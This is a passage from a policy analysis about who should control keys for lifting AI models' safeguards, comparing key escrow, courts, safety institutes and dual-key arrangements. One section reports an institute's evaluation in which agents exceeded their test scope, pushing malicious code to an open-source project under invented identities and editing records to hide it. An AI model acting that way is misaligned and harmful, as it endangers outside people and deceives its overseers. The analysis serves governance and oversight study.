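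Escrow can also increase the number of targets. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer and an institute each have a 2% chance in a given year of losing a key to a thief. If only the developer holds the key, the risk is 2%. If both hold a full copy, the risk rises to 1 − 0.98², or nearly 4%. The institute's copy reduces the risk only if the developer deletes its own and the institute guards the key better. A key that only signs requests to a server is a less attractive target, because a thief would have to use it through the operator, who could cancel it.

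The critics argued in 1997 that the problems they saw with escrow would remain however many agents held pieces of a key, and that dividing a key in half would at least double the agents' costs. The underlying problem was that police wanted decryption within two hours at any time of day. This left little time to examine a doubtful request, and a system that could assemble the pieces that fast would itself be open to attack. Abelson and colleagues noted in 2015 that engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but that the demand for rapid access made this impractical.

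Most applicants who want an AI model's safeguards lifted can wait for an answer. Anthropic already allows itself days or weeks to decide, so an escrow body working at the same pace could keep its key offline and phone the hospital named in an application. A security team responding to an attack cannot wait that long, but a system built entirely around that case would bring back the problems of the two-hour rule.

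The 1997 paper also doubted that anyone could run escrow on the scale required. It expected thousands of products and escrow agents, more than 17,000 American law-enforcement bodies entitled to ask for keys, and hundreds of billions of recoverable keys. An AI scheme would be far more manageable, with a few developers and a small number of keys. But identifying the applicants might be harder, because Clipper's agents were to deal with police and prosecutors, whereas an AI institute would receive requests from private firms, some only a year old, in many countries.

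Government access to encrypted messages was supposed to be secret, and Abelson and colleagues observed that this secrecy removed the best guard against misuse, the key owner's vigilance. With an AI model, the applicant asks openly for the safeguards to be lifted, and the developer usually sees the request. This is only a partial improvement, because the people a misused model would harm do not know about the request.

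Insider abuse is as much a risk for AI as for encryption. An employee may sell a key or give it up to a blackmailer. The 1997 paper warned that abuse can also become official policy, for example if a national agency uses escrowed keys to help its own country's companies. An institute with an unlocking key could similarly approve its own country's security firms quickly and make foreign ones wait, giving technical reasons for every delay.

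In 2015 the group thought that legal jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. They asked whether a British company's messaging service that had to open its users' messages to British police would have to do the same for China. Escrow for AI raises a similar question because the leading American developers have customers worldwide. If the US government held a key, other governments would have reason to want one, or at least a say. A foreign custodian would also be in a weak position, since the developer's home government can overrule it. When American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a British or European institute with a key could not have restored access.

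### Three candidates

The public bodies that know most about frontier models are the UK's AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office. None of them is publicly known to hold an unlocking key for a commercial model.

AISI has no Act of Parliament of its own. The British government created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's minister can therefore change its leadership and purpose without new legislation. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, shifted its focus to crime and national security, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. AISI cannot legally compel developers to hand over models, so it depends on agreements with them. It publishes a good deal, but no statute requires it to publish each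 test. Freedom-of-information law covers the department, with exemptions for commercial secrets and national security.

CAISI is part of NIST, the agency that once stored half of every Clipper key. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in June the Commerce Secretary renamed the institute and gave it new duties, which were to be industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing and to resist what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. None of these changes needed a vote in Congress. The institute's first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in August 2024, were voluntary, so it too depended at first on the companies' cooperation. American freedom-of-information law applies to it but exempts trade secrets.

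The EU's AI Office has a firmer legal basis. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it within its own administration by a decision of January 2024, so the Commission appoints its head and can reorganise it. The powers it exercises come from the AI Act, which the Commission cannot repeal without the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. The Act set August 2026 as the start of this enforcement. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, which limits what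 they can publish about a model.

If AISI were the custodian and refused a customer whom a developer badly wanted to serve, the developer could end the arrangement, and AISI might also lose access for its tests. The AI Office could insist on seeing the model. However, the Act lets it regulate companies that supply models and does not ask it to choose which users get fewer safeguards. All three bodies would need new legal authority before their refusals could bind an unwilling developer.

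A statute would also protect a custodian from its own government. The ministers who renamed and redirected these institutes could tell one to approve an intelligence agency's request or to stop approving foreign applicants. A law that fixed the conditions for release and the length of the director's term would make such an instruction harder to give and to conceal. The Clipper agents worked under rules issued by the Attorney General, without a statute of this kind.

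### An institute with the safeguards off

Public institutes already use models, including GPT-5.4-Cyber, with fewer safeguards than the versions available to the public. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI can switch off developers' cyber classifiers because it is a trusted testing partner. It does this to measure a model's full capabilities, since a test with the classifiers on would partly measure the classifiers. In July 2026, one such evaluation went out of control.

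AISI wanted to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent (a model that works through many steps on its own) tries to solve a hacking challenge. It ran seven models on them, for 122 runs in total. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

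Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These rates do not predict how the models behave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside the intended limits.

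In the most serious episode, an agent submitted a change containing malicious code to an open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence that any of the runs caused real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

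The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to track the evaluation as it ran. Such monitoring could have caught the behaviour sooner.

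AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary. It also stressed that no agent had broken out of its isolated environment or attacked AISI's own systems.

AISI announced that it is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, which its other evaluations already had. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of having it by default. AISI is also introducing live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the scope of a test, and extra checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. It is searching past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. It also planned an independent review by METR, an American non-profit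 that tests AI models, but the two were still settling the scope when the report appeared.

The public knows about the incident mainly from AISI itself. Scientific American repeated the institute's figures, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted its technical paper in a blog post of 5 August. Willison (2026) was blunter than the institute, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies". AISI had published its numbers and admitted fault within about a week of the alert, and many private companies would have been slower. But no independent body had yet confirmed the count.

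In this incident, the user was legitimate, its purpose was sound, and nobody had stolen or misused a key. An escrow agent who had reviewed the application would very probably have approved it. The danger came from the conditions of use, above all the open internet connection and the lack of live monitoring. A review of only the user and the purpose would have missed both. An escrow body would therefore need to set technical conditions for each approval, and the signed request would need a field for network access as well as for the user and the purpose.

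### Testing, advising and unlocking

The argument for giving a safety institute the key rests mostly on expertise. The Clipper escrow agents didn't have to judge a request themselves because a court had already ruled on the wiretap. An application to use an unlocked biology model comes with no such ruling, so someone has to assess what the model could add to the applicant's project and what a malicious user could do with it. AISI and CAISI have staff who measure such things, while a court or an ordinary ministry would have to ask them or the developer.

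An institute's public status is also an advantage, because its income does not depend on whether it approves a customer. Legislators can question a minister about its work, which is more accountability than applicants can expect from a company that decides in its sole discretion.

But an institute that held the key would have interests of its own. AISI tests developers' safeguards, and it depends on their goodwill to do so. If it also decided which of a developer's customers could have safeguards lifted, the developer might be slower to share its next model after several refusals, and the institute might refuse less often in order to see that model. Neither side would have to mention the connection, and it would be hard for an outsider to prove.

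Holding the keys would also create a conflict of interest for an institute when it advises the government on how dangerous a model is. Suppose an institute unlocks a model for a testing firm and someone at the firm uses it to break into a bank. The government would ask the institute whether the model had made the crime possible, and by clearly answering yes, the institute would discredit its own decision. After a series of approvals that caused no harm, the institute might become reluctant to report that a new model was much more dangerous, since it would then have to reconsider permissions it had already given.

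The institute's own government may also apply for access. Police forces, armed services and intelligence agencies have uses for a model that finds flaws in software. AISI works so closely with the security services that such a request would come from colleagues, much as the FBI's requests under Clipper would have gone to two other federal agencies. The developer may be more willing than a government institute to refuse. Anthropic's programme page once listed service to military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers among the factors the company weighed.

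Dividing the three jobs among separate bodies would remove most of these conflicts. The institute could assess what the unlocked model can do and which network controls the work needs. Somebody with no stake in future access to models could decide whether to approve it. A third body could hold the key under fixed rules, as the Clipper agents did, and an auditor whom none of the others appointed could compare the logs with the approvals. Different authorities would have to appoint the three bodies, because three agencies under one minister would repeat Clipper's mistake.

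This division would add expense and delay. NIST estimated that Clipper's escrow would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run, in 1994 dollars, even though its agents exercised almost no judgement. Each handover between bodies takes time, and a comparable open-weight model may appear within half a year. For low-risk security work, one office with published criteria and an outside auditor is probably enough. The full division makes more sense for biology, where an error could be far worse and a research project can usually wait a few weeks.

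An institute that wants to run an unlocked model itself, as AISI did in July, should not also approve the request. A developer could require a separate sign-off for any test that combines disabled safeguards with an open internet connection. AISI now requires its own staff to justify such access, which is a sensible start, but the person who approves it also works for AISI.

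## Courts as authorisers of unlocking

In many countries the police need a judge's permission to search a house or tap a phone. The judge works for neither the police nor the minister in charge of them. An institute that approves its own requests to lift an AI model's safeguards lacks that separation. A court could provide it, though how much difference this made would depend on the role the law gave the court.

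### Three jobs for a court

A court could hold one share of a split key. It could decide each application before the unlocking, as it does with warrants, or it could leave the decision to somebody else and review it later if someone sued.

Courts are poorly suited to holding a key share. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three of the other four custodians could unlock a model after the judge had refused, whereas people expect a court's refusal to be binding. Using or withholding a share does not involve giving reasons, and the judge's part in the panel's decision cannot be appealed separately. If a rejected applicant sued the panel, the case would go to a court system that had taken part in the rejection. Judges also have no special skill at guarding smart cards and backup devices, which is work for technicians.

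Deciding applications in advance is much closer to what judges already do. The applicant files a sworn statement, and the judge applies a legal test and grants, narrows or refuses the request. The developer or an escrow agent can keep the key and use it as the court orders. Clipper's escrow agents were likewise to release their key components only after a judge had authorised the wiretap. A server could check the court's electronic signature on the order, as it would check the custodians' signature on a request.

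A wiretap order permits something that would otherwise be a crime, but no general law now forbids a developer from lifting its own safeguards for a customer, so the developer does not need a judge's permission. For court orders to play the same role in unlocking, a legislature would first have to prohibit unlocking without one, at least for some abilities.

In later review, the court asks whether the decision-maker followed the law. AI companies already use courts in this way. In April 2026 Axios reported that two courts had split over Anthropic's requests to pause a Pentagon designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Later review takes less court time than prior approval because judges see only the contested decisions. However, it would correct wrongful refusals far more often than wrongful approvals. A testing firm that is refused knows it and can sue, while the people whom a wrongly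 approved user might harm usually don't know that anyone applied. Later review would also come too late if a model had already given out a pathogen's design. It therefore suits ordinary security work, where mistakes are usually reversible, and prior approval suits the few uses where a mistake can't be undone.

The US Constitution also limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", meaning real disputes between parties. Warrants are a long-accepted exception. A scheme in which private firms asked federal judges for permission to use a product would probably have to survive a challenge on this point.

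### What a judge would need

The federal wiretap law of 1968 shows how much support a judge has when deciding a one-sided application.

| Need | Federal criminal wiretap | Unlocking a model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Probable cause to believe that someone is committing a listed crime, and ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail | No statute supplies one |
| Evidence | An investigator's sworn statement | The applicant's account of its project and the developer's account of the model |
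| Opposing party | None at first, but a defendant can later challenge the evidence | None, unless the law appoints one |
| Time | At most 30 days for each order | Days for routine security work, hours during an attack |
| Record | Recordings under the judge's seal, and notice to the people named, normally within 90 days of the end | Server logs, if the order requires them |

The legal test matters most when courts authorise unlocking. Suppose a statute required a judge to lift a safeguard if the network's owner had consented, the public model could not do the work, the user could keep the results secure, and the benefits outweighed the risks. The first three conditions are questions of fact that a judge can answer from documents and witnesses. The fourth requires weighing, for example, a hospital's better defences against the danger to strangers, and two careful judges with the same file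 could easily disagree. A legislature could settle more of this itself, for instance by allowing penetration tests with the owner's consent and forbidding work that makes a virus more contagious.

The judge would also need to know what the unlocked model can do that the public one can't. The developer knows this, but it may want to sell access to the unlocked model. A safety institute could testify as an expert witness without being responsible for the decision.

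In an ordinary trial, the judge learns the weaknesses of each side's case from the other side. In an unlocking case, the applicant and the developer may both want approval, which would leave nobody to speak for the people at risk. The law could provide a paid advocate to oppose the riskier applications, with the time and authority to check the evidence. For example, an advocate could phone a hospital and discover that its letter of consent was forged, which a judge reading only the file would miss.

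Courts could handle a small number of applications to unlock models. The American surveillance court described below received 1,614 applications in 2017, or about 147 for each of its eleven judges, who also hear ordinary cases. Thousands of defenders seeking routine access within two days would overwhelm such a court. In emergencies, American surveillance law lets the Attorney General start surveillance at once and apply to the court within seven days. If the judge then refuses, the government normally cannot use what it has collected as evidence. That remedy would be weak for an unlocked model, because the user would still know any exploit learned before the refusal.

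Unlike a threshold signature scheme, a court would at least record its refusals. If judges published their reasons, with sensitive details blacked out, later applicants would have some idea of what to expect.

### A court that hears one side in secret

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the best-documented example of judges authorising dangerous powers in secret. Congress created it in 1978 after revelations that the government had spied on political opponents and activists. The Chief Justice of the United States chooses its eleven judges from the federal trial courts. To watch a suspected spy, the government must show probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. The target is not told about the application and has no lawyer present.

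By the Justice Department's count, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of roughly 34,000 applications from 1979 to 2012. Critics called the court a rubber stamp. More recent figures come from the annual reports of the Administrative Office of the US Courts.

| Year | Applications | Granted unchanged | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1,378 (78.7%) | 339 (19.3%) | 26 (1.5%) | 9 (0.5%) |
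| 2017 | 1,614 | 1,147 (71.1%) | 391 (24.2%) | 50 (3.1%) | 26 (1.6%) |
| 2018 | 1,318 | 985 (74.7%) | 261 (19.8%) | 42 (3.2%) | 30 (2.3%) |

The two sets of figures differ partly because the Justice Department counted only final applications, while the courts' office also counts what happens to drafts. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, described the process in a letter to senators in July 2013. The government normally submits a draft about a week ahead. A staff lawyer reads it and asks questions, and the judge may signal that the application will fail as it stands. The government can then add facts, ask for less or withdraw it. In a second letter that October, Walton reported that 24.4% of the matters submitted over three months had changed substantially because of the court's questions or actions. He also pointed out that judges in ordinary criminal cases had refused only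 5 of 13,593 wiretap applications from 2008 to 2012, so a high approval rate is not unique to secret courts.

The approval rate alone cannot show who is right, because a court that signs everything and a court that weeds out weak drafts early would both approve nearly every final application. The modification figures are more informative, and they make it hard to argue that the court simply signs whatever it receives. But they measure only changes to applications and orders. To learn whether the facts in an application were true, somebody has to compare approved applications with the investigators' files.

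The Justice Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, did this in *Review of Four FISA Applications and Other Aspects of the FBI's Crossfire Hurricane Investigation* (2019). Four different judges had approved the applications, which concerned Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Inspector General found 17 significant errors or omissions. For example, the FBI had left out that Page had earlier been an approved contact of another American agency and had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. When a colleague asked about this before the last application, an FBI lawyer altered an email to describe Page as "not a source", and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The Inspector General found no evidence of intentional misconduct by the case agents who helped prepare the applications, but did not get satisfactory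 explanations from them for the errors.

The Page case could have been exceptional, so the Inspector General reviewed 29 other applications. In a March 2020 memorandum, he reported that the FBI could not find the supporting file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements, with an average of about 20 each. Most of these seem to have been minor. The Justice Department later told the court that it had found two material errors in the 29 applications and that neither undermined the grounds for surveillance.

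Both readings are therefore partly right. The judges' questions changed about a quarter of applications, but the judges could work only with the information they were given. Page's applications passed through FBI supervisors, Justice Department lawyers, senior officials and a judge, nearly all of whom relied on what the same investigators had told them. If a judge and a panel of AI custodians read the same application, the judge would be no better placed to spot a lie in it.

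Congress passed a law in 2015 so that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court would hear arguments from outside the government. The court must keep a list of at least five outside advisers and normally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law. These advisers have changed the outcome of cases. In 2018 they argued against the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans. Judge James Boasberg agreed that the rules broke the law, partly because the FBI kept no separate record of searches about Americans, and in 2019 an appeals court upheld his ruling on the record-keeping.

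No outside adviser took part in the Page applications, because they raised questions of fact and the law called for an adviser only on questions of law. In January 2020, after the Inspector General's report, the court appointed David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, to assess the FBI's planned reforms. He judged them insufficient, but his appointment covered the FBI's procedures in general. An advocate in unlocking cases would need a wider remit that includes questions of fact, because the most likely deception is a false statement about who the applicant is or what a client has agreed to.

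Unlocking also needs less secrecy than surveillance, because an applicant for an unlocked model already knows about the request, whereas a wiretap must be hidden from its target. The court would have to conceal a hospital's security flaws and any hazardous technical detail, but could usually publish the rest.

### Ordering a key-holder to act

A dispute between Apple and the FBI shows that a court can control the use of a key without holding it. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but did not know its passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Apple did not have the passcode either, but it did have the signing key needed to make an iPhone accept new system software.

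On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, ordered Apple to write and sign software for this one phone that would turn off the erasure and let the FBI try passcodes quickly by computer. The order allowed Apple to load the software at its own premises, and the government said that Apple could keep it and destroy it afterwards. The signing key would never have left the company, so in the terms used for AI models, the order was closer to per-use authorisation than to escrow.

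Apple objected that Congress had never given courts the power to demand this, and estimated that six to ten of its staff would need two to four weeks to write the software. It also feared a stream of similar orders once the software existed. The judge never ruled on these objections. The day before the hearing in March, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party might be able to open the phone. A week later, the government said it had the data and withdrew.

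The government had also given the court an incomplete account of its options when it said it needed Apple's help. In March 2018, the Justice Department's Inspector General reported that FBI officials had not asked all the bureau's technical units before going to court. The head of one unit knew of a contractor that was almost 90% of the way to a solution. The Inspector General did not find that anyone had lied, but Apple could hardly have contested a claim about the FBI's private contractors. If an unlocking statute similarly required applicants to show that no weaker tool would do, the judge would need someone other than the applicant to check.

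An order to unlock an AI model would often be less burdensome than the order to Apple. If the developer already runs a version with a filter switched off, as Anthropic does with Mythos, its staff need only change a customer's permission. If the model was trained to refuse and the developer has no version with fewer restrictions, it might have to train one, and its objection would resemble Apple's.

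A court order can also be enforced only against a key-holder within the court's reach. Judge Pym could have punished Apple for contempt, but an American judge has little power over a custodian in another country. A panel spread across several countries to resist pressure from any one government would be harder for any one court to direct.

### Courts as a brake on release

Several American proposals from 2026 would involve judges in decisions about dangerous models, but as reported, none would have a judge approve an individual user's access.

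In a letter of 15 October 2026, Anthropic advised California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on new safety rules. If a review finds that a model poses a serious risk, the company wrote, "the government should be able to ask a court to block it", according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Under the procedure described in Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026), independent evaluators would report dangers to the state's attorney general, who could seek a court order after concluding that a company's models posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. The order could suspend the models' use, including inside the company, or their further development. OpenAI had written to Newsom a week earlier in support of shutdown controls and independent auditors, but did not propose letting a government block a model.

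Anthropic's letter comes closest to addressing custody of the unlocking keys in its discussion of smaller interventions. Anthropic prefers disabling one misbehaving agent, or cutting off one customer, to shutting down a whole model, but it would not require a court's consent before the customer got access.

*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) had set out the proposal in more detail in June, as one of several options for restraining a regulator. Under this option, the agency would have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one itself. If the danger was imminent, a temporary restriction could take effect first, but it would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The framework would also require a developer to publish its test results when it released a model for general access under materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. Outsiders with access to versions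 whose safeguards are reduced or removed would have to protect that access, but the framework lets the developer choose those outsiders.

Anthropic has also shown members of Congress a draft federal bill under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. No other federal agency could halt one. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reported that the judge could suspend a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits, since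 an administrative order forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act.

In September, Senate negotiators discussed the opposite order, in which the government would block a release and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The extent of the government's power was still under negotiation, and CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* relied on unnamed aides and a lobbyist. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that President Trump had suggested he would not sign new AI rules. By late October, the senators had not taken the proposal further.

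| Proposal | Who acts first | What the court does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's letter to California | The attorney general asks for an order | Decides whether to suspend the model |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | The Commerce Department asks for an order | Decides whether to suspend the model |
| Senate proposal | The government blocks the release | Reviews the decision if the company sues |
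| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The commerce secretary issues an order | Enforces the order if the Attorney General sues |

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the unofficial summary in PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final order would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

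The November 2026 elections gave the Democrats majorities in both houses from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two main authors, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican partner. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released the bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and audits. Ted Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, wanted Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the end of the year. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after consulting other officials.

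All of these proposals would use courts or officials to block models rather than to authorise unlocking them. When the government must ask a court to block a model, the model stays available until the government proves its case, so delay favours release. The default is reversed when a user must ask a court to lift a safeguard, because the safeguard stays on until the user proves the case, and delay then favours restriction. The legal tests would differ too. Whether there is a risk of 50 deaths is a sensible test for a whole model, but it would be of little help to a judge deciding whether two named testers may attack one hospital's network for a fortnight.

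A blocking order could still affect unlocked versions indirectly. Anthropic's framework would, in extreme cases, allow access to a model already in use to be restricted, so a court might suspend Mythos and leave Fable available. Until a court did so, the developer would keep choosing its approved users.

### What a judge's approval adds

A judge's approval can give a decision to unlock the authority of the law, but that authority comes mainly from the legislature. When a judge approves a wiretap, elected representatives have already voted on which crimes justify one, what the police must prove and how long the order may last. The judge's independence helps ensure that the police keep to those terms.

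In the iPhone cases, the courts had little guidance from the legislature. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. Pym used it to order Apple's help on the day the government asked, before Apple had replied. Thirteen days later in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, refused to use it to make Apple open a drug dealer's phone. That phone ran older software, which Apple could bypass without writing anything new, so the burden on Apple was lighter than in California. Orenstein had declined in October 2015 to sign an order without first hearing from Apple, and he concluded that Congress had considered giving the government this power but had not done so. The two judges used their discretion under the same sentence of the statute and reached opposite results, neither of which showed what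 the public or its representatives wanted.

An unlocking law that required judges to approve whatever served the public interest would regularly create the same difficulty. A developer could also hire a retired judge to rule on applications, but that arrangement would be even weaker. The retired judge might be fairer than the developer's staff, but would have no more public authority than any other consultant.

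Even under a vague statute, a judge is more accountable than a company. Judges give reasons, must not have a stake in the case and can be overruled on appeal, and applicants can't count on any of these from a company. American federal judges also have some democratic connection, since the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. That connection is weaker for the surveillance court, because the Chief Justice alone chooses which federal judges serve on it. A judge whom voters can't remove is well placed to apply a rule despite public pressure, but has a weaker claim to decide how much risk the public should bear.

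A statute may not give voters control over what a court authorises if the court interprets it in secret. In 2006 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court began to approve the collection of records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, under an Act of Congress that let the government obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Most voters had no way of knowing that the court read the Act this way until June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked one of the orders. The court first explained its reasoning in a full opinion that August. In 2015 a federal appeals court, having heard both sides, ruled that the Act did not allow the programme, and within weeks Congress voted to end it.

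A legislature could prevent much of this for unlocking by specifying which uses it permits and which it would never allow, and by requiring judges to publish their interpretations of the law. It would also have to revise the list often, because open-weight models catch up quickly and judges applying a statute written for this year's models could soon be restricting access to abilities that anyone can download.

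## Joint control by developer and government

In 2026 the United States had no statute on who may use an unlocked model, so judges had no such rule to apply. Developers and executive branch officials settled the question between themselves, company by company and sometimes customer by customer. These dealings are the closest anyone has come to joint control in practice.

### Two vetoes

Under joint control, the developer and the government each have a veto, so a safeguard stays on unless both agree to lift it. Letting either one lift it alone has the opposite effect, because a firm refused by one can ask the other.

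Suppose that the developer and the government judge independently, and that each approves a bad request with probability 0.05 and a justified one with probability 0.6, the illustrative figures used earlier for panels.

| Arrangement | Bad request passes | Justified request passes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer decides alone | 5% | 60% |
| Either side can unlock | 9.75% | 84% |
| Both must consent | 0.25% | 36% |

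Requiring both the developer and the government to approve an unlock lets through a twentieth as many bad requests as the developer would alone, but it blocks nearly two-thirds of justified ones. Letting either of them unlock the safeguards lets through almost twice as many bad requests as the developer would alone.

Looser arrangements can resemble joint control but let one side decide alone when the two disagree. That side is the developer if it must consult officials but may go ahead over their objection. It is the government if officials can order the developer to lift a safeguard, even if the two sides discuss it first.

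### The Thor missiles

The classic dual-key system controlled nuclear weapons. From 1959 to 1963 the Royal Air Force operated sixty American Thor missiles at bases in England. The two governments had agreed in 1958 that any launch would need a joint decision. American law required the warheads to stay in American custody, and Britain did not want missiles launched from its soil without its consent. A British officer therefore held the key that controlled the launch, and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead, so neither country could launch an armed missile alone.

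The British officer could refuse a launch by leaving his key where it was. He did not have to win an argument or a lawsuit first, and if his allies thought he was wrong, they had to persuade him while the missile stayed on the ground. Overriding him would have taken force or extensive rewiring.

Even with its key, Britain was the junior partner in the weapon. An American company, Douglas, had built the missile, and the United States trained the crews, supplied specialised equipment and looked after the warheads. British ministers relied heavily on American engineers to assure them that the circuits behind the two switches worked as agreed. Their veto covered the sixty missiles but not the bombers that the United States could send from elsewhere. The veto could not keep the missiles in service either. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told Britain that US support for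 Thor would end in 1964, and the RAF stood down the last of the missiles in August 1963.

A government with the second key to an AI model would be in much the same position. It would need inspectors to check whether the lock actually controlled the safeguards, its veto would not cover a new model unless the developer fitted another lock, and it could not make the developer keep the model running.

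At a Thor base, both vetoes were physical. In the American events of 2026, the two vetoes differed in kind, and neither depended on a cryptographic key. The developers could refuse because they trained the models and usually ran the servers. The government's veto was its power to ban a model's export, and it could also make a developer's refusal very expensive.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

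The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first leading AI company to put models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department wanted to bring Claude to GenAI.mil, an internal platform, but objected to a clause in the company's terms of use that barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons. The department asked for wording that would allow "all lawful uses" instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026).

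Anthropic would not give way on either point. It maintained that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or in the mass surveillance of Americans, according to a ruling by Rita Lin, the federal judge who heard its case in California, reposted as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its technology. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. If Hegseth had succeeded, the developer would have lost its veto, at least over the government's own use.

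Instead, on 27 February, Hegseth and President Trump announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the company was a supply-chain risk. The department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and told contractors not to use them in defence work. Trump had already ordered every federal agency to stop using them.

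Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached different results.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the measures for the time being | 8 April: judges decline to pause the designation |
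| Final ruling | 27 August: judge sets the designation aside | 25 September: judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |

In March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) barred agencies from enforcing the president's directive. Judge Lin wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). In her final ruling, she called the government's record of its reasons "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment. She also found that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary intent on sabotage.

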